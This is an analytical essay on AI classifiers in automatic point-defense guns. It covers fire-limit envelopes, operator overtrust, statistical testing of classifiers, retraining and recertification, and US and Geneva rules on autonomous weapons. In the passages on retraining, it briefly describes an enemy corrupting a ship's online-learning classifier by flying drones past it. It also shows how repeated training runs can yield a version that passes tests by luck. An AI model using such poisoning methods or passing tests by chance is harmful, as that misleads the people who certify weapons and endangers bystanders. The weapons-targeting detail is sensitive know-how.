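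### When the limits share a radar with the classifier

Critics can object that the limits fail when the measurements behind them are wrong. If a radar fault gives a gull a speed of 200 meters per second, the gull is in G, and the classifier may be using the same bad data. The Patriot battery near Karbala had written criteria but still shot down the F/A-18, because the radar showed a missile that was not there.

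According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, nuclear plants face the same problem with their digital controls, and the established remedy is to use different designs. Bansal and colleagues similarly recommend combining different methods or different kinds of sensor.

A point defense can follow parts of this advice easily, because a round counter, a clock and a mechanical stop on the mount do not use the radar. The computer can also measure speed from both the Doppler shift and successive positions, and flag a track when the two disagree. This check needs care with drones, because their propellers distort the Doppler reading. It also cannot catch every fault, because both measurements come from one antenna. A camera is a better cross-check when the weather allows.

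Hobbs and colleagues describe a stricter precaution in the F-16's system, which will not start an automatic recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot then flies without the protection. A ship under missile attack cannot give up its last defense as easily, so a gun with a suspected fault should probably switch to manual control rather than shut down.

The objection is correct, but it applies to every automatic point defense since 1980. These systems only ever guaranteed that the gun would not fire at anything whose *measured* track lay outside G. Letting the classifier veto shots does not weaken that guarantee, but letting it widen the envelope does, because a wrong label is then enough to expose a gull to fire. Before, the radar would have had to get the gull's speed badly wrong.

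### Pressure to loosen the limits

A crew facing dozens of drones has strong reasons to open closed sectors, raise the ammunition cap and let the gun fire without approval. Limits that look firm in a safety review may therefore be lifted during an attack, when they are needed.

Forces have repeatedly misidentified aircraft during recent mixed attacks. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that another American aircraft shot down an F-16 on December 4, after drone and missile threats near the Strait of Hormuz. All seven crew members in the two incidents survived.

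None of these losses is known to involve a loosened automatic limit. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter jet, rather than a ground battery, fired on the F-15Es. That would make both incidents errors in air combat. They are good evidence that people make mistakes under this kind of pressure, but only indirect evidence that crews would relax a gun's settings.

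Relaxing the limits can also be the right decision. When drones outnumber birds and no friendly aircraft are near, a "drone" label is more likely to be correct, and missing a drone is worse than wasting a burst. The greater danger is that a crew loosens a limit for one attack and forgets to restore it.

The F-16 system is a useful model. Its designers gave pilots a normal setting, a second one with smaller safety margins for low flying, and an off switch. They did so because pilots would not keep using a system that interfered too much. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. A point defense could likewise have a few envelopes that engineers have tested in advance, a timer that returns the gun to the narrowest one, and an outer limit that nobody aboard can change. The settings have to be simple enough for the crew to know what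 each one does. At Karbala, the launchers fired after an officer ordered them to "ready" without intending them to fire.

A fixed outer limit will one day stop a crew from shooting at something that kills them. If commanders won't accept that, their envelope is adjustable, and they should not count on it staying narrow in a mass attack.

### Will operators approve whatever the software recommends?

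The split between fast and slow targets works only if the operator sometimes says no. ARI argues that in combat, supervision turns into "rubber-stamping".

The most worrying experiment is in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024). They showed 135 people a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols, then showed one image again without its symbol and asked which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

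But the participants could not check the adviser's answer because the symbol was gone. They could only weigh it against an uncertain memory, and those who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to defer to the confident adviser. An operator with a sharp live image can check the label, but one who sees only a blur at night or in fog is in much the same position as the participants.

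*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested people on a task more like air defense. They had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail, then received advice and could change their answer. The 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point changed their answer 6.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. These rates can't be compared with the 58.3 percent in the robot experiment, which counts only cases of disagreement.

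The cadets also changed their answer more often when told that the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when told that it was still in testing (4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain why the cadets differed from the public, but skill could explain part of the difference. In practice rounds the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public only 52 percent, so the cadets had less reason to defer.

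Other research supports this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that over-reliance was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, and strongest among online workers with no stake in the result. The effect of time pressure is less clear than ARI suggests. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, cites one study in which hurried people relied more on automation and another in which they relied on it less.

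Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more errors of over-reliance with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. As engineers improve a point defense's classifier, its mistakes become rarer, but operators may also become worse at catching them.

Even so, the split does not fail completely if the operator approves everything. In the imaginary week, the gun would make 13 false engagements and miss three threats, about the same as with widening, and it would still stop every missile. The harm is that commanders who wrongly believe a person is screening the targets may let helicopters fly where they otherwise would not.

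Armies can test whether operator approval is a real check by showing operators recorded gulls labeled "drone" during training and counting how many they approve. If an operator approves nine in ten, the approval step removes only a tenth of the classifier's false alarms. The display can also show the camera image before the label, so operators form their own view first. This may help only a little, since participants in both experiments had already committed to an answer before they received the advice, and many still changed it.

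## How can a classifier be tested, and what happens when it is retrained?

Engineers test a written limit by trying values on either side of it. The invented ship's gun has five limits: a minimum speed, a maximum speed, a miss distance, a range, and the requirement that the object be approaching. Trying a value just below, exactly at and just above each limit, in every combination, takes 162 tests, which a computer can run in under a second. These few tests are enough because the program treats all speeds between its limits alike, which an engineer can confirm by reading its code. For example, if the gun accepts 151 and 999 meters per second, it will also accept 600.

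Such tests show only that the computer applies the limits as written. Patriot's computer might have passed all of them, because the fault was in the criteria it was given for identifying anti-radiation missiles.

A classifier may label two spectrograms correctly and mislabel one that lies between them, and there are far too many possible spectrograms to try. Testers have to estimate from a sample how often the classifier will be wrong on everything else. The Department of Defense published advice on this in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). In slides about the guidebook, CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center, states that "comprehensive testing is no longer feasible" for many AI components. It expects testers to judge capabilities and risks beyond the conditions they tried, which it says will change the cost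 and length of testing.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a classifier gets through n independent trials without a mistake, and let p be its true failure rate. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually ask how high p would have to be for a clean run to become only 5 percent likely, so they solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three and call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

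The table applies it to the ship's own helicopter, which landed 20 times in the imaginary week, or about 1,000 times a year. A failure means the classifier labels the helicopter a threat and the gun fires. The top two rows use the full equation because the shortcut is inaccurate for small samples.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | False engagements the result cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
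| 7 | 35% | 350 a year |
| 20 | 14% | 140 a year |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a year |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a year |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in ten years |

Manufacturers' perfect scores therefore prove little when the trials are few. Bullfrog's seven hits on seven drones are consistent with a miss rate as high as 35 percent. A single failure also requires a lot of extra testing, because it raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. A team that sees one mistake in 30,000 trials needs about 17,000 more trials without a mistake to bring the bound back down to 1 in 10,000.

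The rule is most useful for mistakes that must almost never happen. With birds, some errors are expected. Tong and colleagues' network mislabeled 18 of 571 birds, which puts the true error rate between about 2 and 5 percent, and testing a few thousand more would narrow that range. But trials with birds don't lower the upper bound on the error rate for helicopters. If only 20 of 30,000 error-free trials involved a helicopter, that bound is still 14 percent.

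### Flights, recordings and simulators

Testers can't run 30,000 trials with live fire. At 20 flights a day without a day off, the trials would take just over four years, and by then the enemy's drones and the developers' software would both have changed. Testers also can't send a crewed helicopter toward a loaded gun, so they have to study the worst false engagements with the gun unloaded. They still need live firing to check things such as whether the bullets hit and whether recoil and muzzle flash spoil the camera's picture.

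Flights on one range are not independent trials either. They share the weather, the background and usually the drone model. A common correction divides the number of trials by a factor that depends on how alike they are:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of trials in each day's batch and r is the correlation between results on the same day, from 0 for independent trials to 1 for identical ones. With 300 flights over ten days and r at 0.1, the effective number of trials is 77 and the bound rises from 1 percent to about 4 percent. With r at 0.5, the effective number is 19 and the bound is about 15 percent. Testers can't estimate r from a run with no failures, so they have to assume a value.

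Testing with recordings takes much less effort. The drone-surveillance radar used in Britain and France would collect 30,000 tracks in three to five hours. Those tracks would come from one place in one kind of weather, so testers would need to spread the recording over seasons and sites. Someone also has to identify each object, which would take 83 hours at ten seconds a track, and longer if the only evidence is a smudge on a camera image. But testers can then replay the whole collection through every new version of the software in minutes.

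Simulators can produce what recordings lack, such as thousands of helicopters approaching at odd angles in the rain. Their weakness is that a clean run proves something about the simulator. A real failure must either also occur in the simulation or be a case in which simulation and reality differ, so:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of mismatches

Suppose testers run 30,000 simulated approaches without a failure, then fly 300 real ones to check the simulator and find no mismatch. The upper bound is 0.01 percent on the simulated failure rate and 1 percent on the mismatch rate, so the testers can guarantee only that the real failure rate is below about 1 percent. Adding simulations would barely lower that figure, because nearly all of it comes from the small number of real flights.

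Simulators are better at finding faults than at proving that there are none. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, lists several ways to look for faults. In fuzz testing, a program feeds the software large numbers of distorted or unexpected inputs. Differential testing compares two programs that should give the same answer. Combinatorial testing covers every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. With eight conditions, such as light, weather and load, and three settings for each, there are 6,561 full combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings. These tests will find a fault that appears whenever a loaded drone flies in rain, but may miss one that also requires darkness.

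The manual also requires test data that developers never see. The data must be representative of real operations and include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. It is kept secret because developers who can test repeatedly will eventually pass by luck. A classifier with a true failure rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a company trains 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63 percent. The company could then submit that version with an apparently sound test result, without intending to mislead anyone.

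### When the enemy picks the sample

The rule of three assumes that the trials use the same mix of objects that the weapon will meet. This is a fair assumption for gulls, whose appearance changes little from year to year, but less so for enemy drones, which change partly because their designers want to find whatever the testers overlooked.

Suppose a classifier misses every drone with a certain blade guard, and one drone in 1,000 has it. A random sample of 300 drones has a 74 percent chance of including none with the guard, and the resulting 1 percent bound on the miss rate is correct for that mix. If the enemy then fits the guard to every drone, the classifier misses all of them. Testing 30,000 drones from the old mix would probably have exposed the fault, but if the enemy invents the guard after the tests, no test sample could have included it.

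The US Department of Defense's revised directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing that gives confidence in a weapon "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers can approach this by having a team try to defeat the classifier. The team would report the effort required rather than a failure rate, for example that five engineers with a copy of the software needed three weeks to design a drone it could not recognize. Commanders can use that as a rough guide to how long the classifier will stay effective, although an enemy without a copy might take much longer, unless its engineers were better.

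### New weights on a certified baseline

If a classifier stays accurate for only a few weeks, its developers need to retrain it that often. A safety review can easily overlook the harm caused by delay. Suppose 20 drones a week attack one brigade's vehicles, and five of them are a new model. If the old classifier misses 60 percent of the new drones and a retrained one would miss 5 percent, each week's delay lets through almost three more drones, or about 70 over six months.

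The clearest public account of fast retraining is Lockheed Martin's April 2026 description of Aegis, the warship combat system. According to the company, learning from a mission used to require a full software update, with extensive certification and testing, and took weeks or months. Now the Navy downloads the mission data and sends it to the company's AI center, where specialists use it to update the "weights" files, which hold the numbers that training adjusts. One purpose is to help the radar separate true threats from other tracks. The company says the process now takes days or even hours, because the underlying program stays on the same "certified, combat-ready baseline" while automated tests check each update.

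The baseline protects against some faults. If the surrounding program has not changed, a new weights file should not crash the computer, let hackers in or alter a written limit on where the weapon may fire. But the weights determine which objects count as threats, so certifying the program does not certify its classifications. In the earlier formula based on line spacing, the score depended on a boundary at 40 hertz. If retraining moves that boundary to 100 hertz without changing any code, the score for the drone with slow rotors falls from 0.95 to 0.32.

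The value of the automated tests depends on what they cover. Lockheed Martin cites decades of real performance data, which no maker of a new machine-gun turret has, but gives no failure rates or numbers of trials. An update that takes hours leaves time to replay a large library of recordings but almost none for test flights. Even a full day of 20 flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 14 percent. Aegis also has operators and a much longer reach than a close-in gun, and Lockheed Martin does not explain how much the missiles' automatic modes rely on the new weights.

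The company and the Navy want to go further and process the data on the ship, so that the system learns in almost real time. That would abandon the usual practice of freezing a classifier before fielding it. After a month, two ships that started with the same weights might classify the same drone differently, and a test on one would no longer be evidence about the other. A ship at sea also has few ways to confirm what an object was. If the software learns from its own labels, it can reinforce its mistakes, and an enemy could fly drones past the ship to corrupt its training. Different weights on every ship would at least keep one fault from appearing in every copy.

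### Carrying old evidence over

Retraining can make a classifier worse at something it used to do well, because training adjusts all its parameters together. According to the Pentagon's testing manual, even repeating the training on the same data can produce a different model. Thousands of error-free trials before retraining therefore do not automatically count as evidence that the retrained version is reliable.

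Testers can still reuse some of the old evidence by comparing the two versions. Any false engagement by the new version is either one that the old version would also have made or the result of a new "threat" label, so:

new false-engagement rate ≤ old rate + rate of new, wrong "threat" labels

Suppose testers replay 30,000 fresh tracks through both versions, and the new one labels as drones 50 tracks that the old one did not. People have to inspect only those 50. If all 50 are drones, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the added error rate. If the old version's bound was also 1 in 10,000, the new version's is 2 in 10,000. After ten such updates the bound would be 11 in 10,000, so testers would occasionally have to repeat the full set of trials. The method also works only for traffic like that in the recordings.

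Frequent updates raise the overall risk even if each one is fairly safe. If 1 percent of updates contain a serious fault that testing misses, a gun updated weekly has a 41 percent chance of receiving at least one such update in a year, compared with 2 percent for a gun updated twice a year. A careful army might therefore retrain when a new drone appears in large numbers rather than every week, and keep the previous weights ready so that crews can restore them.

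### What American policy requires after a change

The 2023 directive covers retraining in general terms. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must undergo appropriate testing, as the Pentagon's director of operational testing instructs, to make sure that it has not weakened "critical safety features". Each new or revised "operating state" gets its own additional tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) interprets this to mean that a change in operating state "due to machine learning" would require the weapon to be tested again.

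That interpretation is reasonable, but the directive's wording is less definite. It defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status, which could mean a mode such as standby or tracking. Retraining would leave those modes in place and change which objects move the gun from one to another. The clause about "any further changes" is a firmer basis, since a new set of weights is a change on any reading. Officials must still decide whether "appropriate" testing of a retrained classifier means months of trials or an afternoon of automated ones. The directive's glossary does not define critical safety features either. If a gun no longer has its old speed limit and only the classifier protects gulls and helicopters, the classifier's ability to recognize them ought to count as a critical safety feature.

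The same directive also requires tests of weapons with AI to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the software on new data. The two demands are compatible, because an army that finds a dangerous mistake in a classifier will want to correct it quickly. But testing has to keep up with the retraining, so under the 2024 manual, testers are to match the pace of the model's development and continue testing after the weapon enters service.

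Other official guidance describes the problem more fully than the solution. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that black-box components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". It recommends breaking the mission and the system into parts, testing repeatedly and accumulating the evidence. The department's testing office web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the necessary tools as still emerging.

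Testers provide evidence, but a weapons safety review decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This review is the formal check of a weapon's hazards that a military service makes before allowing its use. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.69* (2014), the services' boards for weapons, fuzes, ignition systems and software jointly review weapons that several services share and produce one set of findings. In slides from the Army's armaments center, Werner (2025) describes a similar approval step for AI in Army weapons, in which people from across the organization review the documents and determine whether the weapon "presents acceptable risk to field".

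### Is retraining a "material change"?

A Pentagon memorandum limits how often these reviews happen for counter-drone weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the policy, which treats delay as an operational risk. It is dated September 28, 2026, and was released on October 2, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). The policy bars the services from repeating a weapon's safety review while its configuration and intended use stay the same, "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to the summary in *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (Newsroom America, 2026). Officials who refuse a request must document their reasons and send them to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organization.

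Hegseth issued a corrected copy, dated November 5, of the counter-drone guidance. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, the corrections remove references to a deputy general counsel and send completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser. None of the reported corrections concerns safety boards.

The rule on repeat reviews makes sense for a gun with written limits. If the Army has examined a weapon, a Navy board that examines the same weapon for the same job will probably learn nothing new, and a base may go undefended during the second review. It is harder to say what counts as the same weapon when the weapon uses a classifier.

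The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly whether retraining counts as a material change, and the summary does not define the term. One reading is that the weights are part of the configuration, like any other software version, so a retrained weapon is no longer the same and the limit on repeat reviews does not apply. Another is that only the certified program is the configuration, and the weights are data, like an updated list of known missiles. Lockheed Martin's description of Aegis, in which the baseline stays constant while the weights change, would fit the second reading well.

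Under the second reading, a review board would have to show that retraining created a new risk before it could review the weapon again, but it may need that review to find out whether there is one. Officials also have an incentive to skip the review, because they have to explain a refusal and they treat a delay as a risk, while a fault in the new weights may take months to appear. The 2023 directive would still require tests, but a manufacturer or program office could run them and pass the weapon without an independent board examining the results.

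A sensible answer would depend on what the classifier's label can make the gun do:

| Role of the classifier | Worst result of bad retraining | Is it a new safety risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts an operator, who decides | More false alarms and missed drones | Only if the operator cannot check the label |
| Can only veto shots that the old rules allow | The gun lets a missile through | Yes for the crew, no for bystanders |
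| Selects targets within loosened rules | The gun fires at a friendly helicopter | Yes |

In the bottom row, the classifier is what protects people, so each retraining should count as a material change until tests show otherwise. A board could avoid repeating the whole review by examining only the new labels and confirming that the gun, ammunition and fixed limits are unchanged. For example, where a no-fire corridor protects the helicopter, the earlier finding about that hazard still holds regardless of the new weights.

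A classifier can also become riskier without retraining. If a board approved a gun for a desert base, there might be far more birds around it at a coastal one. The memorandum's summary makes "use case" one of the conditions, but base defense could count as the same use case in both places. The surroundings can also change at a single base. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* quotes a Pentagon fact sheet that lets commanders extend their defenses beyond the fence line, where the traffic may differ from what the reviewers considered.

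Vincent describes the memorandum as concerning military bases, critical infrastructure and other assets inside the United States, so it may matter little for a tank's active protection system abroad. Civilian agencies provide a further check on domestic systems. In November 2026 five departments agreed on a joint process to evaluate counter-drone technology and keep it from endangering aircraft, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026). The announcement does not mention software updates.

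Under the memorandum, the task force will also keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all counter-drone weapons safety reviews. This store could make quick reviews more trustworthy. If the task force added recordings of birds, friendly aircraft and new enemy drones that no manufacturer had seen, every retrained classifier could be tested on the same recordings within hours. The task force would have to replace the recordings regularly, because developers learn a little about them each time a version fails.

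## Do the rules on autonomous weapons still exempt these systems?

A safety board judges a weapon's hazards, but separate rules govern whether the weapon may select its own targets. The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Both Trophy and Phalanx in automatic mode fit that definition.

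The directive does not ban such weapons, but it normally requires senior officials to approve them twice, before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon's targeting logic and planned use account for the risks to anything that is not a target.

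Automatic point defenses are exempt from this senior review, but not from the rest of the directive. They still have to pass tests and a legal review, and their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

### Four conditions

To qualify for the exemption, a weapon has to meet all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it. The design must let the operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed.
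- Its targets are "materiel", meaning objects rather than people.
- It provides local defense of a ship or vehicle with people aboard, or of a base with people on it. It can be part of a network, and it does not have to stand on the base it protects.
- It intercepts attacks that are time-critical or that come as a "saturation" attack, with many weapons arriving at once.

The conditions match four of the six arguments for accepting automatic defenses: too little time, objects as targets, short range and an operator who can switch the weapon off. They leave out the other two, that few civilians are nearby and that the weapon's rules show in advance what it will fire at.

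With small drones, the main doubt is whether the condition about time is met. The directive's glossary defines neither "time-critical" nor "saturation". A drone that appears 200 meters away is surely time-critical, and six drones at once may amount to saturation, but a lone drone that is still 17 seconds away gives a person time to decide. On a strict reading, the exemption does not cover a gun that fires automatically at that drone.

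In practice the exemption probably still applies, because it depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. A gun that a navy buys to stop mass attacks qualifies, even if it mostly meets single drones. But commanders must keep exempt weapons within their exempt uses, so leaving such a gun in automatic mode where only lone, slow drones are likely might breach the directive.

A neighboring clause exempts supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even if the attack is neither time-critical nor massed. A gun on an uncrewed boat could therefore fire automatically at one slow drone without senior review, although it would endanger a passing friendly helicopter as much as a gun on a crewed ship would.

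None of the exemption's conditions concerns how a weapon recognizes its targets, so a weapon can qualify whether it uses a speed limit or a neural network. Other parts of the directive are relevant to the method, and they apply to exempt weapons too. The people who work with a weapon must be able to audit and explain its technology and data sources, to a degree appropriate to the harm a mistake could cause. Weapons that use AI must also pass tests of the AI's robustness.

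### New software, same exemption

The directive's rule on changed software does not cover point defenses, because it applies to autonomous weapons that senior officials have already approved, and exempt weapons never had that approval. Under the rule, an approved weapon needs a new senior review if developers change its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings so much that the approval no longer fits. A modified exempt weapon needs senior review only if its intended use now falls outside the exemption.

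If a ship's gun selects targets by written limits on speed and course, and engineers have a neural network select them instead, the gun stays exempt because its use is the same. An equally large change to an approved attack drone might well require two new approvals.

Program offices must document their finding that a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not require them to describe the recognition software in that documentation. A Pentagon working group can advise on doubtful cases, but only if a military service or agency asks.

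### Three weapons under the directive

| Weapon | Exempt from senior review? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun with a classifier that can only veto shots | Yes | None that involves the classifier |
| Active protection system that selects drones by itself | Almost certainly | Whether the crew can step in before serious damage |
| Gun station that recognizes drones and people, with a soldier choosing each target | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | Whether it also has an automatic mode |

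The ship's gun is clearly exempt, because a veto can only remove objects from the envelope. A gun whose limits engineers have loosened is also exempt if its users intend it to defend against time-critical or mass attacks, even though its worst case in the imaginary week of tracks was about 500 times as many false engagements.

Doubt about whether ship guns fire only at "materiel" predates machine-learning classifiers. Phalanx is meant to engage high-speed aircraft as well as missiles, and most aircraft have people in them. The directive relies on the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "materiel". If a crewed aircraft counts as an object, as long practice suggests, limiting targets to materiel gives less protection to people in the aircraft than to people on a nearby deck.

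The active protection system is difficult to supervise because it fires a third of a second after detection, too fast for a crew to stop the shot. It can still qualify because the definition refers to "unacceptable" damage rather than to every shot, so a crew that can switch it off after one mistake may be enough. That is reasonable if the mistake wastes an interceptor on a bird, but harder to defend if infantry are 20 meters away or if a faulty update causes the same first mistake on a hundred vehicles.

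The gun station is exempt for a different reason. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if the operator decides which targets to engage, even if software finds, tracks, identifies and ranks them. Adding a "person" class to the software does not affect the exemption as long as a soldier makes that decision.

A weapon that also has an automatic mode counts as autonomous, but if that mode is intended only for local defense against drones, the exemption for point defenses applies. Such a gun could have both software that recognizes people and a mode that fires without approval, yet receive no senior review. Only a setting and an order would keep it from firing at people automatically. Commanders may not use it that way without specific approval, which the directive allows senior officials to give.

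Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) finds that some weapons can already operate on their own and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. For example, the American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator still makes the final decision to strike.

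### A rewrite in 90 days

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

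The senator in that headline is Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine. In a June 12 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) objected to the short deadline and to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He asked Hegseth to explain by June 26 how the new text would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians in host countries. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident in order to get the host country to restrict American bases or flights.

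That warning applies to point defenses more than to most weapons, because they guard bases in allied countries and an enemy can study what a classifier mistakes for a threat. But none of Gallego's six questions is about the exemption.

Just Security's article, published in July, does not discuss the exemption either. It urges the Pentagon to explain how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group", because a weapon that engages only a group chosen by an operator counts as semi-autonomous. The directive counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as such a group, but not a model of aircraft. In the article's example, an operator sends a swarm against a formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

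An operator facing six drones has the same problem, but with seconds to act instead of minutes. Approving all six at once would save time and is probably specific enough, though approving "any drone" would not be. But if the six drones disappear behind a tree line and seven objects come out, one of them a gull, the classifier's output determines which objects count as the ones the operator approved.

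The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of the directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. It did issue its counter-drone policy in the meantime, but Vincent describes that policy as a reform of how the department buys and fields such weapons.

Loosening or abolishing the senior review would not affect point defenses, because they do not go through it. Weaker testing rules or new wording in the four conditions would affect them, since the testing rules also apply to exempt weapons. If the Pentagon dropped the words "time-critical", for example, a gun that fires automatically at lone, slow drones would clearly be exempt.

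### Proposals in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the 2027 defense bill, which it finished on June 10, 2026. The rules largely follow a bill that Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced two days earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). They would write the directive's review process into law. If Congress copied that process unchanged, the exemption would presumably become law too, and the Pentagon could no longer narrow or widen it alone.

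The draft would also require a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Phalanx already has manual control, but a tank's active protection system can offer little more than an off switch.

For a classifier, the records would have to include the sensor data, the score and the exact version of the software in use. Investigators could then rerun the decision, even if they could not explain it as a readable rule.

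The draft's most useful proposal for point defenses is perhaps a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. A burst fired at a gull is too minor to be reported as a disaster, but a few hundred such entries would show how often a classifier is wrong in service. The draft also gives the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of checking that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In June the draft was still a committee's recommendation and needed votes in both chambers.

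ARI, the policy group that wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision, would exempt time-critical defenses. An active protection system would clearly be exempt, but a ship's gun might or might not be. If the exemption covers a type of weapon, the gun could fire without waiting, even at a drone 17 seconds away. If it covers a type of attack, the computer would have to calculate how much time is left and wait for the operator whenever there is enough. It could do that with a written rule, since it already measures range and speed.

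The version based on the attack is better because it allows automatic fire only in cases that justify it, although an operator may still approve whatever the software recommends.

### The duty to review new weapons

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit using each new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the military buys or modifies an autonomous weapon. This duty has no exception for point defenses.

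A legal review can therefore cover what the senior review skips. Lawyers could ask whether users can still limit the weapon's effects once a classifier chooses the targets, and they would need test results to answer. But each government reviews its own weapons and rarely publishes the findings. It is also unsettled how much a weapon must change before it needs another legal review, and a similar question remains open for safety reviews after retraining.

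Governments have discussed that threshold in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) calls for a legal review of any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Replacing written limits with a classifier would surely require a review, and a large retraining might too. The American exemption, by contrast, depends on how the weapon is used, regardless of changes to its software.

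### What the Geneva draft would cover

The draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A system counts even if an operator sets the target's parameters, so a Phalanx crew does not exclude its gun by adjusting the minimum speed. A system also counts if people use it only to destroy objects. The December text left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", where an exemption like the American one would naturally have fit.

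The experts' final session in 2026 made an exemption for local defense less likely, because such an exemption would be based on a system's purpose. In an unofficial, automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair explains that the description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function and had not adopted them.

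The difference matters most for a gun with an automatic mode that its owners do not intend to use. Directive 3000.09 can exempt the gun because of its intended use, but on the chair's reading it is an autonomous weapon because it can act as one.

At the same session, Turkey's delegate offered a way around this, reading the draft's requirements for human control as allowing autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person has authorized beforehand. This nearly describes an active protection system. If other governments adopted the same reading, they could keep such systems fully automatic without a written exemption.

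A point defense that counts as an autonomous weapon could still be legal. The December draft would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires. It also calls for limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and for a way to deactivate the weapon in time. A short-range gun with a no-fire corridor and an ammunition cap could meet most of these requirements whether or not it uses a classifier.

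Two provisions matter more for learned software. The first bars a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. A frozen classifier would comply, but the plan for Aegis ships to learn at sea might not unless a person approved each update. The second, which appeared in the July 2026 version, required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A neural network meets the explainability requirement only in part, though written limits meet it easily.

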